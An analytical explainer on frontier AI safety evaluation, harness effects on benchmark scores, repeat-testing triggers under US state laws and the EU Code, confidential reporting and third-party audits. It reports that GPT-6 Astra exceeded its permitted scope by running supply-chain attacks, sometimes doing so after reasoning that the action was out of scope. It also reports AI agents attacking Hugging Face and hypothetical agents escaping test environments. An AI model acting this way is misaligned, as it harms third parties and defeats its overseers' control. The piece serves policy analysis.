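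Both institutes have also seen details of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, including the filters' design, scores and known weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. This access is closer to AL2 than what most private evaluators get. In return, state testers offer developers benefits such as national security expertise. But a company can decline the next test, and an institute that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, though AISI has published some. AISI has no legal right to its deep access. The Commission does have a legal right to access, but does not appear to have used it yet.

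### The test of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's public release, with the cyber classifiers off. AISI tested whether the model would attack software outside the scope of a simulated security exercise while working on it. The main measure was how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install and trust. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

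Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to exclude any target not on a permitted list, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

A test of the public version could not have produced this result. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such activity, so an evaluator would have seen interrupted attempts or none, and a rate near zero would mostly have reflected the filters. AISI also needed to read the model's reasoning, because Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. AISI could not have distinguished this from a misunderstanding using only the list of completed attacks.

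The 29.2% figure indicates how much depends on the released product's filters. It does not estimate how often that product, with its filters in place, attacks someone. OpenAI's account of the safeguards Astra needs lists unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from misuse by criminals. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could make the figure too low or too high, because a model that suspects a simulation might behave more cautiously, or might take more liberties because nobody can get hurt.

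### Developers' objections and the proposed answers

Security is the developers' strongest objection. Every evaluator with deep access is another target for hackers, and some evaluators are small organisations with weaker defences than a large AI company. The usual answer is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators work through a restricted API or in a secure room on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of everything an evaluator opens. The Code requires background checks on contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights. When the UK government introduced AISI, it said the institute might develop tools such as secure ways to fine-tune models.

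Developers also worry about trade secrets, especially their training data and how they select it. Other industries routinely protect secrets with confidentiality agreements, escorted visits and supervised reading rooms, and a company can redact details that do not affect the result. But a strict confidentiality agreement may prevent evaluators from publishing, and a developer who supervises a test can learn the questions. Secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer where evaluators can use data but not copy it, might eventually protect both sides. For now they are cumbersome because everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

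Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage these risks, but they argue largely by analogy with other industries, and a stolen model could do more harm than leaked accounts. Developers are therefore right to be cautious about handing over weights. But this is a poor reason to keep evaluations short, since an evaluator who gets four weeks instead of one, through the same API, sees no new kind of confidential information. The drawbacks of a longer evaluation are the extra staff time and a later release.

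The law can also restrict what a developer may show. American law controls information about nuclear weapon design, regardless of who wrote it, and export rules can treat showing certain technical data to a foreign national as an export. A transcript in which a model explains how to alter a pathogen is hazardous even where sharing it is legal. Government testers with security clearances can handle some of this material. For other evaluators, the Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an acceptable method, in which the model works on a harmless problem that requires similar skills. The evaluator then has to show that success on the harmless problem predicts success on the classified one, which is difficult without access to the classified problem.

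## When a model must be evaluated again

An evaluation before release measures a model with the tools, surrounding software and computing budget it has at the time. After release, the developer may train the model further, connect it to a web browser or let it reason for longer before it answers. Customers write programs that break a long job into steps, store notes and check the results. Any of these changes can make the model more capable, although only further training changes its weights.

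Small improvements can matter a lot in long tasks because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the attack in about 5% of attempts (0.97^100). If better software raises the rate per step to 99.5%, the model succeeds in about 61% of attempts (0.995^100). Real attackers can often recover from a mistake, so these figures only illustrate the effect. But a developer that tested the model before the upgrade would have a badly outdated result.

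### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs AI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

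With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
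| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when the settings match. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

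A careful tester who had only the standard harness could easily have missed this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that scores typically level off as a model gets more time to think. The last three scores in the standard column seem to follow that pattern, with gains of 4.5 and then 3.4 points. If the gains had kept shrinking at that rate, the score would have levelled off at about 73%, so the tester would have wrongly estimated the model's ability.

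OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. Outsiders can make such improvements too. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source kit for building agents, claims that its harness raised the score of Claude Opus 5, a model already on sale, from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's unverified claim about its own product, so it deserves some caution.

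### What the scores say about dangerous abilities

The Astra result shows that a poor harness can hide most of what a model can do. Hacking, like these games, takes many steps and requires the model to remember what it has already tried. A developer that tested hacking with a harness that kept no record of earlier attempts could therefore honestly report a reassuring score for a dangerous model.

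A developer that adds similar memory features two months after release may cause a similar jump in performance. The comparison does not measure a gain after release, however, because both harnesses were available on the same day. It also does not show that Astra is dangerous, or that a better harness would improve its hacking by a similar amount. As ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Better memory might also do little for an amateur biologist whose main difficulty is handling cells.

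ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a third harness. Astra wrote map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. A model given one general tool can therefore build many others, so a risk assessment that lists only the tools the developer supplied may be incomplete.

A repeat test needs to run the new version in both the old harness, to show whether the model itself has changed, and the best harness now available, to show what a capable user could do with it. Mixing results from the two harnesses causes confusion, as when news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness.

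### "Substantially modified" in the state laws

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's law use the same phrase. None of the three laws defines the phrase, but a large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

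A company could base its definition on added training compute, a measured jump in ability or a committee's judgement. It has a reason to prefer a definition that rarely applies. In Illinois, the duty to report starts in January 2027, a year before companies must publish the framework that explains the phrase.

A substantial modification also requires only a report, so if the company's framework does not call for a new test, the report can summarise the previous test.

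It is unclear whether adding new software around an unchanged model counts as modifying it. California and New York define an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might include its tools. But all three laws also refer to a model "in combination with other software", which suggests lawmakers saw the two as separate. A company can therefore plausibly argue that adding a tool does not modify the model.

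Later training has one clear legal effect, which is that it can push a model past the compute threshold, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Further training above the threshold has no such automatic effect.

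### The Code's triggers

The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) has three kinds of trigger. First, signatories must run lighter evaluations at points they choose and justify in their frameworks. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing power per answer or new tools. If the results are worrying, they must look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment.

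The signatory must also repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, additional tools, more computing power per answer, new uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. A signatory may therefore have to reassess an unchanged model when someone develops a better test, or a harness like the one OpenAI described in July.

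If a deliberate change to the model triggers the new assessment, the signatory must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, the signatory has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not specify.

Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe" for every identified risk. A new assessment does not have to repeat parts of the old one that are still appropriate.

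### A template for company frameworks

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn these rules into a schedule. METR wrote it for a hypothetical company, drawing mainly on the Code, and does not present it as a recommendation or as sufficient to make risks acceptable.

Under the template, the company runs a lighter evaluation each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a more efficient training run counts for more. A run that grows from 10^25 to 10^26 effective FLOP would trigger three of these evaluations. After release, doubling alone is a poor trigger because fine-tuning may use only a small fraction of the original compute, so the template adds a test after every phase of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. It also requires tests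 when benchmarks show new abilities, and before the company gives the model new tools, gives new teams access to it or uses it to run significant internal operations.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who sets the trigger | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The developer defines "substantially modified" | None |
| Code: lighter evaluation | Points in time, compute, development, access or tools | The developer, with reasons | Only if the developer chooses one |
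| Code: full assessment | First release; anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | The Code, but the developer applies it first | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| METR's template: lighter evaluation | Doubled effective compute, post-training, new tools, wider access, major internal use, new benchmark abilities | The template | None |
| METR's template: full assessment | First release; material changes | The template, following the Code | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

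### Four changes to one model

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company with the weak virology quiz, releases its most capable model in January. In March it gives the model a web browser and a place to run code. In May it releases a version fine-tuned on laboratory notebooks, using 1% of the original training compute. In June it cuts the price by 90%. Tarn has signed the Code, and all three state laws are in force. Tarn's framework defines a substantial modification as one that adds more than 10% to the training compute.

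| Event | State laws | Code of Practice | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: first release | Transparency report | Full assessment before release | Full assessment before release |
| March: new tools | Nothing | Full assessment before release, if the change is material | Lighter test first; full assessment if the change is material |
| May: fine-tuned version | Nothing | Full assessment before release, if the change is material | Lighter test after training; full assessment if the change is material |
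| June: price cut | Nothing | Full assessment, if longer use materially changes the risk | No lighter test specified; full assessment if the change is material |
| July: six months after release | Nothing | Full assessment and updated report | Full assessment |

The fine-tuned version shows the weakness of Tarn's definition. If the notebooks raise the model's success rate on virology problems from 30% to 55%, Tarn has made a potentially dangerous change, but 1% is far below its 10% limit. A definition based on a ten-point rise on any relevant test would have covered this version. Tarn's auditor in Illinois would check whether the company applied its own definition, which it did.

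The price cut is the easiest change to overlook because Tarn's engineers do not alter the model. If each attempt to break into a server costs $10 and has a 0.1% chance of success, a criminal with $1,000 can make 100 attempts and has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^100). After the price cut, the same money pays for 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to 63%.

The Code's grounds for an update include more computing power per answer and material changes in use, so it can cover the price cut. But Tarn might argue that a new price is not a deliberate change to the model. If that were accepted, Tarn would have to finish the assessment within a reasonable time, not before the price changes. The lighter tests in METR's template would detect the problem only if somebody reran a benchmark with the larger budget.

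If an outside programmer published a much better harness in August, the state laws would not require Tarn to do anything, because it would not have released a new version. The Code could still require a new assessment, but Tarn would have to notice the harness first. The Code does require Tarn to monitor how people use the model after release.

### Models used only inside the company

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Apollo considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses of these models. Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards and with privileged access to the company's systems. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a model for internal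 research had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. A test required only before public release would have come too late for that model.

Under the state laws, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a new version used only internally does not trigger a transparency report, no matter how capable it is. The developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use. The laws set a schedule for these summaries but not for tests, and the company's framework again largely determines what counts as a sufficient assessment.

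Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run. Under the guidelines that METR quotes, everything the provider later develops from that run is part of the same model. An internal version of a model already on the European market therefore appears to be covered. The main dispute is over models that a company trains separately and never releases.

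The law firm Weil reads the Act's Recital 97 and the Commission's guidance as generally excluding purely internal models, provided they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four interpretations of Article 2 that would include internal models, along with objections such as the exception for scientific research and development. The exclusion Weil describes may cover fewer models than it seems to, because a company that uses an internal model to write code or produce training data for its commercial models could struggle to show that the internal model is not essential to them.

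Signatories of the Code have promised to proceed with developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues take this to include a signatory's own internal use. But the Code expressly requires a full assessment only before market release and when there are grounds for updating a Model Report. Until then, oversight of internal use depends largely on the lighter evaluations and on whether the company chose trigger points that cover it. METR's template covers internal use better than a schedule based only on release dates, because it requires a test before the model gets new internal tools or responsibilities.

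### Releases a few weeks apart

If each evaluation takes the 20 business days that the Code suggests, a developer that releases a material upgrade every three weeks has to start each round of evaluations before the previous one ends. It would release about 17 upgrades a year, and evaluating each one separately for the Code's four specified risks could require as many as 68 evaluations.

The Code reduces this load by letting signatories reuse results that are still appropriate. For example, if an upgrade improves only the model's image editing, the developer doesn't need to repeat the virology tests, provided it has checked that nothing else changed. Signatories acting in good faith may also send the AI Office a full Model Report up to 15 business days late if they send an interim one first, but they may not delay the assessment.

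A practical arrangement is to run a short set of tests on every version and a full evaluation when the scores change noticeably. The short tests must be hard enough that scores can still rise, because a model that already scores 98% cannot show much of a gain. Developers should also compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation. Suppose a ten-point gain triggers a full evaluation and each of five upgrades adds three points. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, none of the upgrades triggers a full evaluation, although the model has gained 15 points.

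Frequent releases can also take older models off the six-month schedule, which applies only to a company's most capable models. An older model may still have millions of users and keep getting better tools. The duty to respond to material changes remains, but nobody has to check for them on a fixed date any longer.

### Whether a safety margin can replace later tests

A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a model's measured ability and the level it considers unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues say the margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, abilities the tests missed, and safeguards that may stop working. A large enough margin would make some repeat tests unnecessary.

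The danger level for cyberattacks in METR's template shows how this could work. A model reaches that level if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose Tarn's model can manage only two-hour problems, which leaves a fourfold margin. If each upgrade lets it solve problems 1.5 times as long, three upgrades bring it to 6.8 hours and the fourth takes it past the limit, to about ten. If the first test brought out only half the model's ability, it could already solve four-hour problems, and the second upgrade would take it past the limit.

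The size of the margin therefore depends on a forecast of improvements that nobody has measured yet. At low reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 17.5% to 98.0% when the harness changed. A developer whose margin allowed for every jump that large could release very few capable models.

Developers can make a smaller margin easier to defend by testing likely changes in advance. The Code already requires their tests to match the tools and software they are planning or considering for the model. In January, Tarn could have tested the browser it intended to add in March and given the model ten times the usual computing budget. The tool upgrade and the price cut might then have needed only a brief check. This would not have helped with the fine-tuned version, which did not exist yet, or with an outsider's harness.

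The Code also requires the Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Tarn could write that its case fails once the model can solve four-hour hacking problems, then test the model on a few such problems after every upgrade. Tarn would then have time for a full evaluation before the model reached the eight-hour level, unless a single upgrade more than doubled the length of the problems the model could solve.

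## Confidential reports to governments

When a repeat test shows that a model has become more dangerous, the developer may be the only one who knows. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to send some of their risk assessments to a state office in confidence. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a much fuller report. Under the three state laws, a company that discovers its unreleased model would help someone build a weapon may not have to send any state a confidential report about it.

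### The federal duty of 2023

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which briefly required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Illinois now uses the same threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The federal order required companies to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, and to report red-teaming results, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop.

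The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order applied whether or not a company released its model. None of the later state laws requires companies to report all their dangerous test results in this way.

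### What the states receive

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The office coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells the office in writing.

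The law does not specify what a summary must contain, so a company could send two paragraphs without any scores or description of the test.

The words "internal use" also exclude a lot. They cover, for example, the risk that a model writing the company's own software might evade the company's monitoring. Tests of whether customers could use the model to make a virus are about its release, so the results belong in the public transparency report.

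The Illinois General Assembly copied the Californian clause with a few changes. The summaries go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and a company that wants a different schedule apparently needs the agency's agreement. The duty seems to begin when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, because the clause has no start date, unlike the framework and audit clauses in the same section. Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a technology vendor's guide, gives the start as January 2028.

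New York's summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes two reporting channels there, including one for critical safety incidents. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the office may adopt rules to carry out the law. It might therefore be able to require the details that California's law leaves out.

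| | California | Illinois | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | Emergency management agency | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Frequency | Every three months, or the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | By release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
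| Content | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | The same | Model Report with test results, methods and the case for release |
| Public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Exceptions at least for trade secrets and danger to life | Confidential, but open to a request under the EU's access law |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, at least for a false answer to a formal request |

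California has the same ban on misleading statements as Illinois, with the same good-faith defence. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it should also cover the confidential summaries. New York's original act banned only knowingly false or misleading statements, according to the National Law Review. The state would therefore have had to prove what the company knew. The replacement act follows California's law much more closely, so California's test probably now applies in New York.

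A false summary is still hard to catch because only a few officials can read it. They can compare it with the company's public documents and earlier summaries, but neither California nor Illinois gives them an express right to demand the tests it is based on.

### The European Model Report

The AI Office receives far more detail. A signatory's Model Report describes the model and its training, explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, and gives the methods and results of its evaluations. It also includes samples of the model's answers and any available reports from external evaluators. The signatory may not redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it to.

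The report is due by the time the model goes on the European market, so officials may open it on the same day customers start using the model. If the signatory uses the Code's option to submit an interim report, the full one arrives after the release. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a company to get the AI Office's approval before a release, and a company does not have to submit a Model Report for a model it never puts on the market.

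A provider that hasn't signed the Code does not have to write a Model Report, but the AI Act requires it to keep technical documentation, including its evaluation results. The provider has to give this documentation to the AI Office only on request, so the office needs to know enough to ask for it.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and security interests in the information it receives. It still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, so confidentiality need not stop the Commission from telling the public about a serious danger. The EU's general law on access to documents also applies, so anyone may request a document. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It can also refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist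 could therefore argue for access to a Model Report, whereas California exempts its summaries from disclosure as a category.

It is not clear whether a company could be fined for lying in a Model Report. The Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but mentions this alongside the Commission's formal requests, and signatories send their Model Reports without such a request. The AI Office could avoid the problem by formally requesting the same information. A misleading report would also breach the Code, so the company could hardly rely on the Code to show that it complied with the law.

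### Reasons for secrecy, and its cost

The best reason to keep these reports confidential is that a thorough one can help criminals. To explain a biological risk properly, a company may have to identify the laboratory step that the model makes easier and the kind of request that gets past the filters. Reports can also reveal how a company trains its models, which would help its competitors.

A third argument is that companies will be more candid in private. An engineer may be willing to write "our monitoring misses a third of these attempts" for six officials but not for every journalist and rival. This is plausible, but the state laws don't stop the Attorney General from using a confidential summary as evidence in a lawsuit if it shows that the company ignored its own framework. A cautious lawyer will therefore edit confidential summaries too, which is easy because the laws don't specify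 what a summary must contain.

Because these reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the agency understood them or acted on them. Suppose a company reports in March that its agents have twice tried to leave their test environment, and in July they succeed and attack a hospital. The public would want to know whether an official had read the March summary, asked a question or passed it to someone who understood it. The exemptions from public-records law would keep the summary secret, and an agency that had ignored it would have little reason to say so.

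From 2027, California will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. From 2029, Illinois will publish a yearly report, which can include any other information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Neither state has to reveal how it handled the internal-use summaries. Both could publish how many they received, how many led to further questions and how long the answers took, without helping terrorists or competitors.

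### California's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem the law tries to solve as an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that officials can check and future lawmakers can use.

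The Carnegie report describes how California sorts incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape the state's approach for years. It also concludes that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Ten months after the law took effect, California was still getting advice on how to decide which reports to look at first.

If ten companies reported every quarter, Cal OES would receive 40 summaries a year, and one analyst could read them all. It is much harder to recognise that a reassuring paragraph describes a weak test, like Tarn's virology quiz. An analyst with the right background might look for a sudden gain in ability, a safeguard that failed, or a test that has been dropped since the last summary.

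Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Cal OES, which suggests that the office is recruiting people who know the subject. But one appointment does not show that it has enough of them, and companies want the same people. Another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Illinois has at least provided funding by requiring large frontier developers to share the cost of administering its law.

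Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the Californian approach "trust but verify" and credit it with giving public bodies the power to check companies' claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports the critics, since it requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers send but not the internal-use summaries. An official who doubts a summary has to ask the company to volunteer more information or try to interest the Attorney General in the case.

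### One dangerous finding

Suppose that by 2028 Tarn has replaced its quiz with a serious test. On 3 April its testers find that the version without safeguards can guide a novice through the hardest step in making a dangerous virus. Tarn sent its latest quarterly summaries to the three states on 31 March. It plans to release the model on 15 May, with filters that should block such requests.

In April Tarn has no duty to tell any of these authorities about the result. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and Illinois within 72 hours. New York's original act also set a limit of 72 hours, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. But under the definition the three states share, an incident generally involves actual harm, such as a death, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control, and a test result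 is neither. The AI Office should already know the model exists, because Tarn had to notify the Commission when the model passed the EU's compute threshold, but the office has not seen the result. Federal testers will learn of it only if Tarn has invited them to test the model or decides to tell them.

A worried employee could change this. In California, staff responsible for managing such risks may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe Tarn's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the company may not punish them for it. A contractor who worked on the same test lacks this protection. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended extending it to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*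 (2026).

On 15 May the AI Office receives the Model Report, which includes the test scores and Tarn's argument that its filters make the risk acceptable. The office can question Tarn, test the model itself and, in a serious case, have the Commission restrict the model's availability. State officials learn only what Tarn publishes that day in its transparency report, and Tarn may redact details from that report to protect public safety.

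None of the three laws lets state officials stop the release. If Tarn's framework ruled out releasing a model with this ability, the Attorney General could sue Tarn for breaching it. States can also use older laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The suit came four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

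Tarn's next confidential summaries are due on 30 June, 88 days after the finding and 46 days after the release. Tarn needs to mention the finding in them only if it assessed the finding as a risk from internal use, for instance because an employee might misuse the unsafeguarded version. In this case the confidential channel is slower than the public one and may carry less information.

If Tarn cancels the release and keeps the model for its own research, there will be no transparency report and no Model Report. The states might still learn of the finding through the quarterly summary, but only if Tarn connects it with internal use. In Illinois, an auditor might come across it months later in the company's records. The 2023 federal order would have required Tarn to report the result to the government even though it never released the model.

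Newsom's panel also proposed shortening California's deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. This would not speed up Tarn's report, because nothing that meets the definition of an incident has happened. The panel's proposal to widen the disclosure rules to loss-of-control cases like the Hugging Face attack would not cover a biological test result either. Two other recommendations, listed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), could matter more. Independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment might let an outsider make Tarn's discovery in April, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency would give officials a way to act on it. The legislature would still have to require somebody to tell those officials about the discovery.

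## How an auditor checks a developer's claims

Officials who receive a company's confidential report mostly have to take the company's word, but an auditor with access to its models, records and staff can check its claims. The value of the auditor's opinion depends on how precise the claim was, what evidence the auditor saw and whether the company hid anything. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit still relies on the company's honesty.

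### From a claim to an opinion

Tarn, the imaginary company, now has a model that can guide a novice through the hardest step in making a virus, and Tarn relies on filters to block such requests. Suppose it publicly claims that "our safeguards stop novices from obtaining help with a pathogen". An auditor cannot test this claim as worded, because "novice" could mean a schoolchild or a chemistry graduate, and "help" could mean a fact from an encyclopaedia or the solution to a failed experiment. Tarn also hasn't said which products the claim covers or how long a novice might keep trying.

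The auditor and Tarn therefore have to start by agreeing on a claim that testing could show to be false. For example, Tarn might claim that in all its public products, fewer than 1% of people without laboratory training can get the model to solve any problem on a fixed list within ten hours.

Next, the auditor should set the criterion, including how much evidence to require, before seeing any results. By the 3/n bound, supporting Tarn's 1% claim would require about 300 novices to try and all fail, while 30 failures would support only a claim of 10%.

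The auditor also needs a standard for judging whether 1% is good enough, since at that rate 100 out of 10,000 people who tried would get through. Brundage and his co-authors would let auditors draw on laws, industry practice and the company's own promises, but acknowledge that no accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier AI. Newsom asked his expert panel whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

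The auditor then gathers evidence, such as transcripts, filter settings, release approvals and interviews, because published reports are rarely enough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the most detailed reports at the time, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the other two left out.

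After testing the evidence, the auditor writes an opinion that states what the audit covered, what it left out and why, and how confident the auditor is. The wording matters because "we found no evidence that novices can get help" is a much weaker statement than "we confirmed that the filters were on in every product". If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should hold that against it, as financial auditors do.

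Under the proposal, Tarn could correct factual errors in a draft and fix problems before publication, so the published opinion may describe a company that has improved since the auditor's first visit. The opinion cannot force Tarn to fix those problems, however. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

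### Repeating a test, running another and reading the records

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, gives the most detailed account of the available methods in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The methods it describes catch different errors, so an auditor who uses only one can easily miss a serious problem.

Repeating the company's own test catches mistakes in how the company ran or scored it. A second team may find a bug in the grading program, or find that a slightly different prompt changes the result. The Forum advises concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

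Results close to a threshold are also the hardest to confirm. Suppose Tarn must add safeguards once its model solves 50 of 100 virology problems, and it reports 48. If the model has an independent 48% chance of solving each problem, a second run still has about a 38% chance of reaching 50. An auditor whose run reaches 50 therefore hasn't proved that Tarn made a mistake. Averaging ten runs would cut the typical error from five points to about 1.6.

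An auditor who repeats a test exactly also repeats any flaws in its design. If Tarn's testers asked each dangerous question once, in plain English, an auditor who does the same will get the same reassuring refusals. An auditor who designs a new test might have novices rephrase their questions, switch languages or spread a request over several accounts, which can reveal weaknesses that Tarn never thought of. If the new test finds nothing, that is weaker evidence, because the result depends heavily on the testers' skill, and the Forum warns that some of the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release.

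Neither kind of test shows how Tarn made its decision. Only the records could show that managers approved the release on Monday, before the safety test finished on Wednesday. A reviewer can also ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. A reviewer who checks Tarn's reasoning may also notice that it concluded nobody can get through because no tester did.

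Documents describe how a system is supposed to work. If an engineer turned off a filter to make the chatbot faster, the paperwork may still look perfect, and somebody has to test the product to discover the change.

### Why AVERI wants to audit the whole company

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. He learned there that companies were working out the norms for safety testing by themselves, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It advocates outside audits of the leading AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute aims to work out how to make such audits effective and universal.

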